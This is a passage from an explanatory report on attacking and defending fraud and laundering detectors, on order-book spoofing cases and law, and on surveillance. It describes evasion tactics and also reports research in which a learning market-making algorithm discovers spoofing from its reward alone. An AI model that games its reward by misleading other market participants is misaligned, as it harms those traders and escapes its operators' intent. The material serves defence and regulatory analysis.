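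The attacker also controls too many accounts. IBM's generator follows dirty money through every later payment, including a criminal business's spending on wages and supplies. Any account that receives such a payment counts as criminal, so the attack may redirect money to an employee who has no part in the scheme. The attacker's 6,357 accounts also belong to many separate simulated criminals, whom the test treats as one organisation. In their paper on *Amatriciana*, a detector that scores accounts instead of payments, Di Gennaro, Panebianco and colleagues (2025) count only 3,170 launderers in the same dataset.

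These tests also assume that attackers can redirect payments at no cost, and they do not check account balances. Suppose A sends £5,000 to B, who sends it on to C. If the attack sends A's payment to D instead, B's payment to C remains in the data, although B may no longer have the money to make it. Some of the altered networks are therefore infeasible by the standard described earlier.

### Where the tests understate it

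Other assumptions make the results too optimistic. The detectors and the defence both learned from complete labels, and the defence has to know which training payments are illicit before it can redirect them. A bank could apply adversarial training only to the laundering it had already found. Heijmans and colleagues also kept amounts and times fixed, and they acknowledge that a model trained only against redirected payments may remain vulnerable to changes in either. Nobody has yet tested their defended model against the edits in TransXion.

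The comparison between IBM's data and real laundering is also weak. Altman and colleagues report that two of their patterns account for about one transaction in 21,000, almost the same rate as Starnini and colleagues found at a major Italian bank. But the Italian figure includes only the cases that a search found, and converting those 855 cases into a rate assumes about ten transactions in each. Laundering that the search missed, or that follows other patterns, could look different.

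The most serious limitation is that each bank sees only its own part of the network. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) measured the effect on a simpler graph-based detector. On average, a single simulated bank could see only 7% of the network within two steps of its customers, and its detector did not work reliably. Pooling data from the 50 largest banks raised the visible share to 42%, and the detector then matched its modest performance on the full network.

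A detector that reads so little of the network might lose less PR-AUC when an attacker redirects payments, but only because it caught less laundering before the attack. The attacker could also send the money to another bank, where the first bank cannot follow it, and the tests do not cover this.

Sharing a model without sharing customers' data helps only partly. In Östman and colleagues' simulation, detection improved slightly for most models as more of the 12 banks joined, but stayed well below what the models achieved with pooled data. Losavio, Fenoglio and Gjoreski (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, found that banks could usefully share two transaction counts for each outside account, even with strong privacy protection. When banks instead shared the network's internal summaries, the noise needed to protect customers made the summaries useless for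 detection.

A bank can make its own test more realistic by keeping only the payments it would see, hiding the labels it would not have, and limiting the attacker to the accounts of one simulated gang. IBM's public data identify the bank on each side of every payment, so the first change requires only a filter.

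## Choosing defences for fraud and laundering models

When a test finds a weakness, the bank can reject suspicious inputs, retrain the model, change its features, or add another check after the model scores a payment. All of these cost money or inconvenience honest customers. They can also stop working once attackers know about them, so Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing a defended model with attacks adapted to its defence. A bank would therefore rerun the evasion test after each change, assuming the attacker knows about the new defence.

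### Rejecting impossible records

In its simplest form, input validation rejects records that break the data's rules, such as a payment of −£50, before the model scores them.

Categories, stored as rows of zeros with a single 1, need their own check. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat such a row as invalid if it contains a value other than 0 or 1, more than one 1, or no 1. But a row without a 1 can be legitimate, because the dataset may lack a column for that customer's category. If a bank starts accepting a new type of card before it updates its tables, a check that requires a 1 will refuse every customer with that card.

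Validity checks stop careless attacks, but the loan test described earlier showed that they do not stop an attacker who follows the rules from the start. They do even less against a thief who pays through an ordinary shop, because any payment the shop can send is already valid. The checks are most useful for loan applications and other forms where the applicant fills in many related fields.

The bank can test the checks by regularly submitting records it knows are invalid. A sudden rise in rejections just after a software update probably means the update broke the bank's own data feed.

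### Clipping extreme values

Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Zeng and colleagues clipped numbers more than three standard deviations from the training average and compared this with other defences. The table gives PR-AUC under attack, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | No defence | Clipping | Adversarial training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.108 |
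| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.453 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov, simulated payments | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.577 | 0.093 |
| Card payments, anonymised | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.580 | 0.794 |

The attacks obeyed the data's rules and changed only mutable features, except on the anonymised card payments.

Clipping did not help on any of the four datasets, probably because the attack could move a feature by only 0.1 standard deviations, so nearly all the altered values stayed far inside the limit. But clipping also changes genuine extreme values, which are often the best evidence of fraud. If payments average £80 with a standard deviation of £250, the limit is £830, and the model can no longer distinguish a £5,000 theft from an £830 purchase by amount. A bank can check for this harm by measuring recall on unaltered frauds with and without clipping. If it is worried about extreme values, it can send those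 payments for review without changing the numbers.

The ensemble column does not show whether averaging several models is a good defence. The other three columns describe one type of neural network, while the ensemble averages logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. Its 0.794 on the anonymised card payments may come from the averaging or from including XGBoost, which scored 0.774 alone on the same data under a different attack. A clean test would attack the ensemble and each of its models in the same way. Zeng and colleagues call the column a comparison between models.

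### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. It produced the only large improvement on the loan data. Under attack, the undefended model scored 0.105, worse than the 0.20 expected from random ranking, which means the attack had made defaulters look safer than other borrowers. After adversarial training, the model scored 0.316 under attack, slightly more than the 0.308 the undefended model scored when it was not attacked.

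If a defended model performs better under attack than the original model did when it was not attacked, the bank should also test it with an attack that needs no gradient. The training may have improved the model's ordinary performance as well, but it may also have made the gradient less useful to the attack without removing the weakness. The evidence from the payments data is weaker. PR-AUC rose by 0.041 on IEEE-CIS and 0.076 on Sparkov, but the standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.023 to 0.052. The attack used in training was also the same type and size as the one used in the test, which favours the defence.

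Zeng and colleagues altered the model's features directly. The method that Melo and colleagues developed at Feedzai alters the payment and carries the change through to the features:

1. Train a boosted-tree model on ordinary payments.
2. Take a sample of known frauds and search for changes to the amount, time, location or card that lower each one's score, within a cost budget.
3. Update the features to match the altered payment.
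4. Put the altered frauds into the training data, still labelled as fraud, and train the model further.
5. Attack the new model, because its weaknesses may differ, and repeat until its performance under attack stops improving.

The third step is the hardest, because moving a payment by six hours changes which other payments fall inside the daily window. Recalculating everything for each attempted change would take too long. For counts that cover many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value at the new time. For a single card's history, they trained other models to predict the new values. They dropped the features that these models predicted badly, and this did not significantly reduce the fraud model's performance.

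The experiment used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent, with the first ten weeks for training and the last six for testing. Before adversarial training, the model caught 58% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest payments. The main measure was the area under the curve of the share of frauds caught against the share of honest payments flagged, counting only the part up to 1% of honest payments because a bank could not handle more false alarms.

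Moderate attacks cut the undefended model's area under the curve by about 30%, and the strongest ones reduced the model to random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced the area by 4% to 7% when there was no attack. These percentages don't measure financial losses. If recall fell in proportion to the area, a 7% reduction would take it from 58% to about 54%.

A model trained against weaker attackers, who could not switch cards, withstood small attacks better than models trained against attackers who could. In validation, altering 5% of the training frauds was enough, and altering more lowered performance on ordinary payments.

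A model's success against altered versions of known frauds is weak evidence that it will catch new kinds of fraud. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four detectors of network intrusions, each set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic. The detectors caught a far larger share of altered versions of familiar attacks than of attacks of a type left out of their training. The gap ranged from 23.5 percentage points for a random forest to 71.8 for a neural network. Results may differ for payments, but a bank can run the same check by leaving one fraud scheme out of the training data and measuring how much of it the model catches.

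Training on altered single payments may also miss schemes that build up over several payments. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system at the payment company Ant International that infers fraudsters' apparent aims from their sequences of past payments, then generates new sequences that serve the same aims. The company adds these to its training data. In the company's tests, this improved detection more than other ways of generating fraud data did, but the system can imitate only fraudsters the company has already identified.

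### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector learns what normal records look like and flags those that differ. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, and a record it rebuilds badly is probably unusual. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each record is on its own, and unusual records take fewer splits to isolate.

Crude attacks are easy to spot this way because they change features independently and produce strange combinations. A fraudster who spends £45 on groceries near the cardholder's home leaves almost nothing unusual to detect. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, explain that checking one feature at a time misses inconsistencies between features, and isolation forests can miss subtle ones. They propose comparing each record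 only with normal records that received the same decision. A combination that is common among frauds but rare among honest payments then stands out if the model approves it. For tree-based models, *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) instead uses the set of end points that a record reaches across all the trees.

An attacker who knows what the bank considers normal can aim for it. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, built an attack that changes a record's compressed form and then rebuilds the record, which tends to keep its features consistent with one another. These are their results against a neural network:

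| Data and attack | Fooled the model | Altered records flagged as outliers | Fooled the model and looked normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites, projected gradient descent | 96.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Phishing sites, compressed-form attack | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German loans, projected gradient descent | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| German loans, compressed-form attack | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

On the phishing data, anomaly detection would always have stopped the crude attack but rarely the careful one. On the loan data, it would have stopped the careful attack more often than the crude one, because 1,000 records were too few to train the careful attack on what normal loans look like. A fraudster without a large set of genuine payments might have the same difficulty. The crude attack escaped detection on most of the loans, so simple attacks are not always easy to detect.

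These tests probably overstate how well the careful attack avoids detection. The attack and the outlier check used the same compressed form, so the check was not independent. The published formula also compares a record's distance from normal with a cut-off meant for the squared distance. For the phishing data, the cut-off is 26.3 when it should be about 5.1. If the code does the same, a correctly set detector would catch more of these attacks.

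Attacking the anomaly detector itself can do much more damage. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that seven undefended image detectors scored between 0.7% and 16.6% under attack on a standard set of photographs. Random ranking would score 50%, so the detectors usually ranked abnormal pictures as more normal than normal ones. Payment detectors may not fail as badly, because a fraudster controls only a few features, whereas an image attack can alter every pixel.

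The attacker's knowledge also mattered in *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical monitoring that trained anomaly detectors only on the patients with the most regular readings. This raised recall by 16.2% against black-box attacks but by only 3.93% against white-box ones. Other studies leave out attackers who know about the defence. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for instance, assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors it proposes. None of these studies tests a payment anomaly detector against someone who knows how it works. A bank can run such a test itself by searching for payments that pass both the fraud model and the anomaly detector.

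False alarms are the main drawback of anomaly detectors. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million monthly payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 60% of them while flagging 1% of honest payments. It flags 600 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so about 94% of its alerts are wrong. Honest customers make unusual payments when they buy a car or go on holiday, so an anomaly is a better reason to ask the customer to confirm a payment than to refuse it. If the detector flags almost no confirmed frauds that the main model missed, it adds little except false alarms.

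### Watching for probing

An attacker searching for a weakness in a model usually has to query it with many similar payments. Each payment may look normal even when the overall pattern does not. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several ways to detect such patterns. One compares each account's queries with its earlier ones, another stores a short fingerprint of each query and looks for matches, and a third flags accounts whose queries often score close to the threshold.

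Honest payments can trigger the similarity checks too, because thousands of customers paying for the same £9.99 subscription would look much like an attacker's search. Checks on single accounts fail when the attacker has several. In the attack that Lunghi and colleagues designed, the attacker loses a card with each refusal, so the bank would not see a long series of queries on any one card. It has to compare payments from different cards that share something else, such as a shop, a device or a delivery address. The bank can test its monitoring by replaying the queries from its own evasion test, spread over as many cards as the threat model allows.

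### Monotonic models

In a monotonic model, raising a chosen feature never lowers the score. An ordinary model might flag a £700 transfer but approve one of £760 because many honest customers pay £760 in rent, so a fraudster could evade it by stealing more. If the model is monotonic in the amount, changing the amount can help a fraudster evade it only if they steal less. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) makes the same point about fake social-media accounts. If only a larger following can lower the score, the attacker has to pay for followers.

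The protection is complete when the attacker can change features only in the direction that raises the score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves this for a stated threat model. An attacker can add payments to a stolen account's history but cannot delete any, so if the score never falls as the number of earlier payments rises, adding small purchases can't lower the score through that feature. The guarantee does not cover a feature such as the payment amount divided by the customer's average, because an attacker can lower this ratio by first making several large, ordinary-looking purchases.

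Monotonic models have a reputation for missing more attacks, because harmless features can no longer lower the suspicion score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) cite an earlier malware detector in *More Is Never Less* that lost about 13% of its detection rate in this way. Their own detector lists an app's features, converts each into a set of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position. Adding harmless code can't lower any of those values. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded the detector, but the attackers could only add code, not remove or disguise it. The detector performed about as well as the best ordinary ones.

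A similar design might suit laundering, where criminals can hide suspicious transfers among ordinary spending. Suppose an account has three transfers that score 0.9 and seven purchases that score 0.1. Its average score is 0.34. Another 90 such purchases would cut the average to 0.12, but the highest score would stay at 0.9. However, busy accounts would get more false alarms. If 1% of honest payments score 0.9 or more, an honest account with 100 independent payments has a 63% chance of at least one such score.

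Standard software for boosted trees can enforce monotonicity during training, usually with little loss of performance. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the effect on five credit datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random borrower who repaid. The loss in AUC ranged from almost nothing to 2.9%, and was typically below 0.2% on large datasets. Koklev did not test the models against attacks. Fraud is also much rarer than default, so a bank should measure how much recall its own model loses.

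Constraining a feature in the wrong direction can do harm. Thieves sometimes test a stolen card with a tiny purchase, so risk does not always rise with the amount. Koklev leaves a feature unconstrained when the evidence about its direction is mixed. A tester can check a constraint by varying the feature across its range, keeping the others fixed, and confirming that the score never moves the wrong way.

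### Relying on features the attacker cannot change

The simplest way to stop attackers from exploiting a mutable feature is to remove it. For detecting fake Twitter accounts, Kireev and colleagues found that removing every feature an attacker could buy reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. On the payments data, removing the mutable features left an accuracy of 68.5%, and adversarial training was a reasonable alternative when attackers had small budgets. A model trained against attackers with $10 was 69% accurate, but one trained against attackers with $30 was only 66% accurate. That is worse than the model without the mutable features, which also can't be fooled by changes to them.

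A bank can also keep a feature that attackers can easily change but limit its influence. Suppose the device type and email domain together can move the invented bank's *z* by at most 0.8. A transfer with a *z* of 1.5 will then stay flagged however the attacker changes those two features. The 2021 paper on security classifiers uses the same idea to protect high-confidence detections.

Attackers may be able to change features that look fixed. For example, a criminal can't change the age of their own account but can buy an older one. If confirmed frauds increasingly come from long-established accounts, the bank should treat account age as a feature attackers can change and include the price of buying an old account in its threat model.

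### Extra authentication and human review

A bank can ask the customer to confirm a suspicious payment with a code or in the bank's app instead of refusing it. This stops a thief who has only the card details, and most honest customers can still pay. It fails if the thief controls the customer's phone or persuades them to hand over the code, or if the customer has been tricked into making the payment themselves. The bank should track the fraud rate among confirmed payments, because a rise suggests that criminals are getting past the check. It should also count the honest customers who abandon their payments when asked to confirm them.

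Authentication does little to stop laundering, since the launderer may be the real account holder. The bank then depends more on human reviewers, who are often overloaded. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) attributes much undetected laundering to the time experts spend discarding false alerts.

Analysts can sometimes prevent more loss by reviewing payments with the highest expected loss first, rather than those with the highest fraud scores. A £40 payment with a 90% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of £36, while a £2,000 payment with a 10% chance has one of £200. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that combines several risk scores and decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. The business can limit either the number of investigations or the amount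 lost to fraud.

An attacker who understands such a system will keep each payment small. Fifty linked £40 payments, each with a 60% chance of being fraudulent, have a combined expected loss of £1,200, although no single payment would be large enough to reach an analyst. The bank should therefore add up the expected losses of payments that share a device or payee. To check whether analysts are coping, it can mix old, confirmed frauds into their queue and count how many they recognise.

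### Weighing fraud prevented against good customers refused

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a month, including 1,000 frauds of £300 each. Refusing a good payment costs it £12 on average: £4 to handle the complaint and £8 because one refused customer in 50 leaves, at a cost of £400. The bank could replace its current model with an adversarially trained version, or it could keep the current model, lower its threshold and ask for authentication instead of refusing payments. The second option challenges 10,000 good payments, and 10% of those customers give up, but it stops 90% of the frauds it challenges.

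| Option | Good payments lost | Frauds stopped, no attack | Frauds stopped, under attack | Net benefit, no attack | Net benefit, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2,000 | 700 | 400 | £186,000 | £96,000 |
| Adversarially trained model | 2,400 | 670 | 620 | £172,200 | £157,200 |
| Lower threshold with authentication | 1,000 | 765 | 630 | £217,500 | £177,000 |

The net benefit is the value of the frauds stopped minus the cost of the good payments lost. Adversarial training costs the bank £13,800 in a month without an attack and gains it £61,200 in a month with one, so it is worthwhile if attacks occur in more than 18% of months (13,800 ÷ 75,000). If each refusal costs £50, this break-even rate rises to 39%. Above £165 per refusal, adversarial training would lose money even in a month with an attack.

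Authentication does best here, but only because it stops 90% of the frauds it challenges. If criminals could pass half the challenges, its net benefit would fall to £115,500 without an attack and £93,000 with one, both worse than leaving the current model alone. Customer annoyance matters less, since authentication would still do best if we counted a £1 loss for each of the 9,000 legitimate customers who pass the check.

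### An order for adopting the defences

Validity checks should come first, because they need few resources and seldom affect honest customers. The bank can then remove features that attackers can change and that add little to detection, and make the model monotonic where the direction of risk is clear. Both changes are easy to test and leave fewer weaknesses for later defences to cover.

Authentication should usually come next for payments, with human review for the largest expected losses. Adversarial training can follow if the bank still finds profitable, feasible attacks in its own tests. It takes more work, but the bank can reuse the attack code from those tests. Anomaly detection and monitoring for probing are best added last and used to prompt a further check, because they raise many false alarms and a careful attacker may avoid them. The bank can leave out clipping unless its tests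 show a benefit.

For laundering, human review has to replace authentication, so reducing false alerts comes earlier than it does for fraud. A bank with few confirmed laundering cases should also delay adversarial training, because it would have few examples to train on.

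## Recognising spoofing in an order book

A spoofer can mislead a trading model by distorting the order-book imbalance described earlier. Suppose buyers are bidding for 500 shares at £100.00 and sellers are offering 500 at £100.02, so the imbalance is 0. The first 100 shares on offer belong to a spoofer, who now adds bids for 1,500 shares at £100.00. The imbalance rises to (2,000 − 500)/(2,000 + 500), or 0.6. A model that has learned to expect a price rise when the imbalance is that high buys the spoofer's 100 shares at £100.02. The spoofer then cancels the 1,500 bids, and the imbalance falls to 0.11.

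The spoofer has gained £2 compared with selling at once for £100.00. The risk is that somebody accepts the false bids. They are queued behind genuine bids for 500 shares, but a sale of 2,000 shares would fill them all, and if the price then fell by 2p, the spoofer would lose £30. With those gains and losses, the trick is profitable on average only if it fails in fewer than one attempt in 16, so a spoofer has good reason to cancel quickly.

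Each additional false bid has less effect. Another 1,500 would raise the imbalance only from 0.6 to 0.75. This may help explain a result in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), which simulated a market with ten traders who predicted short-term prices from the order book. Spoofing cost those traders money, and their losses grew with the size of the false orders up to a limit.

Real traders respond to imbalance. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) studied six large Nasdaq stocks and called a book "buy-heavy" when its imbalance exceeded 1/3. In the invented case, slightly more than 500 false bids would push the book past that threshold. The paper's figures imply that market orders to buy Apple totalled about 33 shares a second when the book was buy-heavy, 20 when it was balanced and 9 when it was sell-heavy. An order to sell Cisco shares at the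 best price had a 17.7% chance of trading within five seconds in a buy-heavy book, compared with 10.1% in a balanced one.

Most of those surpluses of buyers were presumably genuine, so the figures don't measure how well a fake surplus works. A Korea Exchange study that Cartea and colleagues cite provides better evidence. It used data that identified each trader and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits.

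### Layering and quote stuffing

Layering is a form of spoofing in which a trader places false orders at several prices on the same side of the book. Suppose there are 500 shares at each of the best three prices on both sides, and a spoofer adds bids for 750 shares at the second price and 750 at the third. The imbalance at the best prices is still 0, but across all three levels it is (3,000 − 1,500)/4,500, or 0.33. Only a model that uses data from beyond the best prices would react. The false orders are also less likely to trade at the second and third prices than at the best price. Navinder Sarao, whose trading US authorities linked to the 2010 flash crash, used layering in stock-index futures.

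Quote stuffing means flooding an exchange with orders and cancellations to slow its systems or other traders' computers. The orders can be tiny and on both sides of the book, because they do not need to suggest that the price will move. A sudden rise in messages may reveal quote stuffing but not a spoofer who sends one large order. To find the spoofer, an investigator looks for a trade on the opposite side that benefited from the order.

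US regulators do not separate the terms so clearly. In 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, listed overloading an exchange's quotation system as an example of spoofing.

### Why a cancelled order proves little

Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the spread between the two prices. They cancel most of their orders, because if the price moves by a penny, they have to replace their old quotes or risk trading at a bad price. In the Nasdaq data, when the book was balanced, traders cancelled between 75 and 88 buy orders for every 100 new ones, depending on the stock. A detector that flagged every trader with a high cancellation rate would mostly flag honest firms.

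The law distinguishes spoofing from honest market making by the trader's intent when placing the order. An honest market maker is willing to trade at the quoted price and cancels because something changes, whereas a spoofer, as the law usually describes one, never wanted the order to trade. Both can send identical messages to the exchange, so a single cancelled order provides almost no evidence of intent.

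A long record is more useful. If a trader's large orders normally have a 5% chance of trading, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that 200 in a row fail to trade is about 1 in 28,500. The trader could still have an innocent explanation, such as bidding far below the market in case of a crash. An investigator would therefore check whether the trader's small orders on the other side traded unusually often while the large ones were in the book.

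### The rules in the United States and the European Union

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing in US futures markets by amending the Commodity Exchange Act. As Cartea and colleagues explain, the Act's definition depends on whether the trader meant to cancel the order before it could trade. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, reckless trading does not meet this definition.

The Dodd-Frank ban does not cover shares, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on older laws. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of transactions that creates apparent activity or moves a price, if the purpose is to induce others to trade. This wording fits spoofing awkwardly because spoofers do not intend their false orders to become transactions. Cartea and colleagues write that court decisions have roughly filled the gap, though not clearly. The SEC can also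 use general bans on fraud. Most of these require it to show intent or recklessness, but section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act requires only negligence.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends much less on intent. Article 12 covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It explicitly includes algorithmic trading and covers orders that overload the book or make genuine orders harder to identify, including quote stuffing. A trader can defend an order by showing that it had a legitimate reason and complied with an accepted market practice. Intent matters more in criminal cases, because a separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise market manipulation only when it is serious and intentional.

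### How prosecutors have shown intent

In 2015, a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the Dodd-Frank ban on spoofing. His programs placed a small order on one side of the book and large ones on the other, and made about $1.4 million in under three months. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer who wrote the software testified that it was designed to avoid having the large orders filled. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017, distinguishing his orders from those that a trader is willing to have filled but cancels when a condition is met.

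JPMorgan agreed in September 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing in precious metals futures, US Treasury bond futures and US Treasury bonds. According to the CFTC, its traders placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders over about eight years. The CFTC also found that the bank failed to stop the spoofing despite alerts from its own surveillance system, questions from the exchange and a complaint from one of its traders. The bank had already detected some of the suspicious trading, so a more accurate detector would not have solved the whole problem.

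Spoofing can look very different from the textbook version. The SEC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Mingran Wang, a California day trader, manipulated more than 150 thinly traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies. On 23 January 2023, he placed nine orders to sell a Japanese motor manufacturer's securities, each for only 100 shares. He cancelled each of the first eight after three or four seconds. The best offer fell from $7.38 to $7.04 in less than half a minute.

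About twelve minutes later, he began buying 4,400 shares through a different broker at about $6.87, midway between the best bid and offer. The next day, he used false bids to raise the price and sold the shares for $7.15 or slightly more. He made about $1,270 and accounted for all the trading in that security on both days. The orders were small, but the market had so few others that they could change the best price. A test based only on imbalance would have missed this because he was moving the price rather than building a long queue.

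His notes were unusually direct evidence of intent. In one, he wrote "Most important thing is to hide" and listed methods such as varying his trade sizes, switching between securities and trading less often. In another, he noted the need to accept some losses. He also wrote that one broker's questions seemed to concern money laundering and not his trading.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, reports that he pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. He made more than $1.3 million over about three years, an average of roughly $430 per instance. The SEC (2026) announced that he had also agreed to a civil judgment and that the court would decide the financial penalties.

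### Traders who learn from the book

Real cases rarely show what prices would have been without the false orders. A simulation can run the same market twice, once with the spoofer and once without. Wang and Wellman did this in a 2017 model, which they summarise in *Market Manipulation* (2020). The ordinary traders used the order book to form beliefs about the price. Spoofing pushed prices significantly higher, and the spoofer profited.

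*A cloaking mechanism to mitigate market manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) compares traders who learn from past market activity with "zero intelligence" traders, who do not. Spoofing can mislead only the first group, but ignoring the order book to avoid being misled would mean giving up genuine information. The paper proposes that the exchange hide a set number of the best price levels on both sides of the book. False orders at those levels would then mislead nobody, although honest traders would also lose sight of the real orders there.

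### A manipulator and a detector that both learn

Wang and Wellman then studied a manipulator that adapts to surveillance. Their original manipulator bought shares cheaply, placed large false bids just below the best price to push it up, and then sold. A neural network learned to distinguish the manipulator's orders from a market maker's. A second network rewrote the manipulator's orders to look like the market maker's, while changing them as little as possible. The researchers retrained the detector on the rewritten orders and repeated the process twice more.

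| Trader | Average payoff | Effect on price, compared with the original | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manipulator | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First adaptation | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same strategy without false orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |
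| Honest market maker | 121 | 15% | – | – |

Each adaptation almost completely evaded the existing detector but also weakened the manipulation. By the second round, the manipulator was earning less than it would have by trading without false orders. The third adaptation's effect on the price was little more than the market maker's. That figure is above zero partly because the measure treats price moves against the manipulator's direction as zero, so chance alone produces a positive average.

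This evidence is encouraging for regulators but limited. A detector can be useful even if manipulators evade it, provided that evading it removes their profit. With the first adaptation, however, the manipulator still kept about 44% of the extra profit from spoofing, and a real regulator would not immediately receive thousands of correctly labelled examples of the new method. The perfect scores after retraining also come from distinguishing one kind of simulated manipulator from one kind of simulated market maker, while real markets have many more types of honest trader.

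The payoffs probably overstate how profitable spoofing is, because the researchers discarded simulations in which the original manipulator failed to trade in the first stage or moved the price by less than ten ticks (the smallest permitted price steps). This left 10,944 of 30,000 simulations. They used simulated orders because too few real ones have been confirmed as manipulation.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof without instructions

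All the manipulators so far were designed to deceive. Cartea and colleagues asked whether an ordinary market-making algorithm could arrive at the same behaviour by itself. At each step, their algorithm can place a small or large limit order on either side, buy or sell immediately, or do nothing. Its reward is

change in wealth − α × (shares held)²,

where α sets how strongly the market maker dislikes holding shares. Nothing in the reward mentions other traders or false signals. The researchers count it as spoofing when the algorithm places a large order on one side and follows it with an order on the other.

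The Cisco figures show why this sequence can be profitable. Suppose the algorithm wants to sell one share while the book is sell-heavy. An ordinary sell order has a 6.7% chance of trading within five seconds, so two attempts have a combined chance of about 13% if the book stays sell-heavy. If the algorithm instead begins with a large buy order, the model assumes that the book becomes buy-heavy, and a sell order in the next five seconds then has a 17.7% chance of trading. But there is an 18.5% chance that the large order buys another share. The algorithm may do better by spoofing unless α is so high that this risk outweighs the benefit.

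The researchers proved that spoofing is the best strategy for some range of α if two main conditions hold. First, sell orders must be more likely to trade than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy book. Second, the probabilities must change in the expected order as the book moves between these states. They report that all six stocks met the conditions at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. In one simulation with Amazon data, a market maker that started with no shares spoofed about 25 times in 50 five-second intervals. Spoofing becomes less attractive as the spread narrows, since there is less to gain from a limit order.

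This does not show that algorithms on Nasdaq are spoofing. The researchers calculated the best strategy for a model of the market, and some of the model's assumptions make spoofing unusually safe. For example, no more than one share of the large order can trade, whereas the spoofer in the invented case could be left with 1,500. The model also ignores the effect of imbalance on future prices. In the main version, a large order always tilts the book, but the result held when the researchers relaxed this assumption. For most stocks, it held until the order failed to tilt the book 20% to 50% of the time, but for Cisco and Intel the limit was only 4% to 20%.

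A firm can use the same method to check its own algorithm. It can measure how often orders trade at different levels of imbalance, run the trained algorithm in a simulated book that responds to its orders, and count the spoofing sequences. If these sequences become less frequent when the simulated traders stop reacting to imbalance, the algorithm is probably exploiting that reaction.

### What this does to a legal test of intent

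If nobody programmed the algorithm to spoof, it is hard to say who intended to cancel the orders. The firm wanted profit and chose the algorithm's reward, but may not have known about the sequence of orders. Looking for intent in the program doesn't help much either. In the model, every order that has not traded expires before the next step, so cancellation is planned for genuine orders as well as misleading ones.

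The algorithm may also do better when its large order is filled, because it can quickly sell the extra share in the order book it has just skewed and earn the spread. In one Amazon example, spoofing was worthwhile only when the algorithm did better if its large order was filled. Such an order could mislead other traders without meeting Dodd-Frank's definition of spoofing, and Cartea and colleagues conclude that the Act has limited reach.

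The EU rule is easier to apply because a regulator can ask whether the orders were likely to mislead. Under US securities law, the SEC could argue that a firm was reckless or negligent if it released a learning algorithm without checking it for manipulation. Intent would be easier to show if the firm discovered the pattern and left the algorithm running. Investigators would need the reward formula, the training records and the firm's test results in place of a programmer's instructions or a trader's notes. EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms for unintended behaviour, so some of those records should exist.

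A rule that identifies spoofing by its effects is also hard to apply, because a large genuine order can lead other traders to trade in the wrong direction too. The regulator still has to decide when a signal is false, and without evidence of intent it must infer this from how the trader behaves across many orders.

### How surveillance finds spoofing

Exchanges, brokers and regulators begin by reconstructing the order book from individual messages. The reconstruction has to be precise because a spoofing sequence can be over very quickly. Wang and Wellman reproduce an example from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which a trader used false orders to buy cheaply, then reversed them to sell at a higher price, all within 0.6 seconds.

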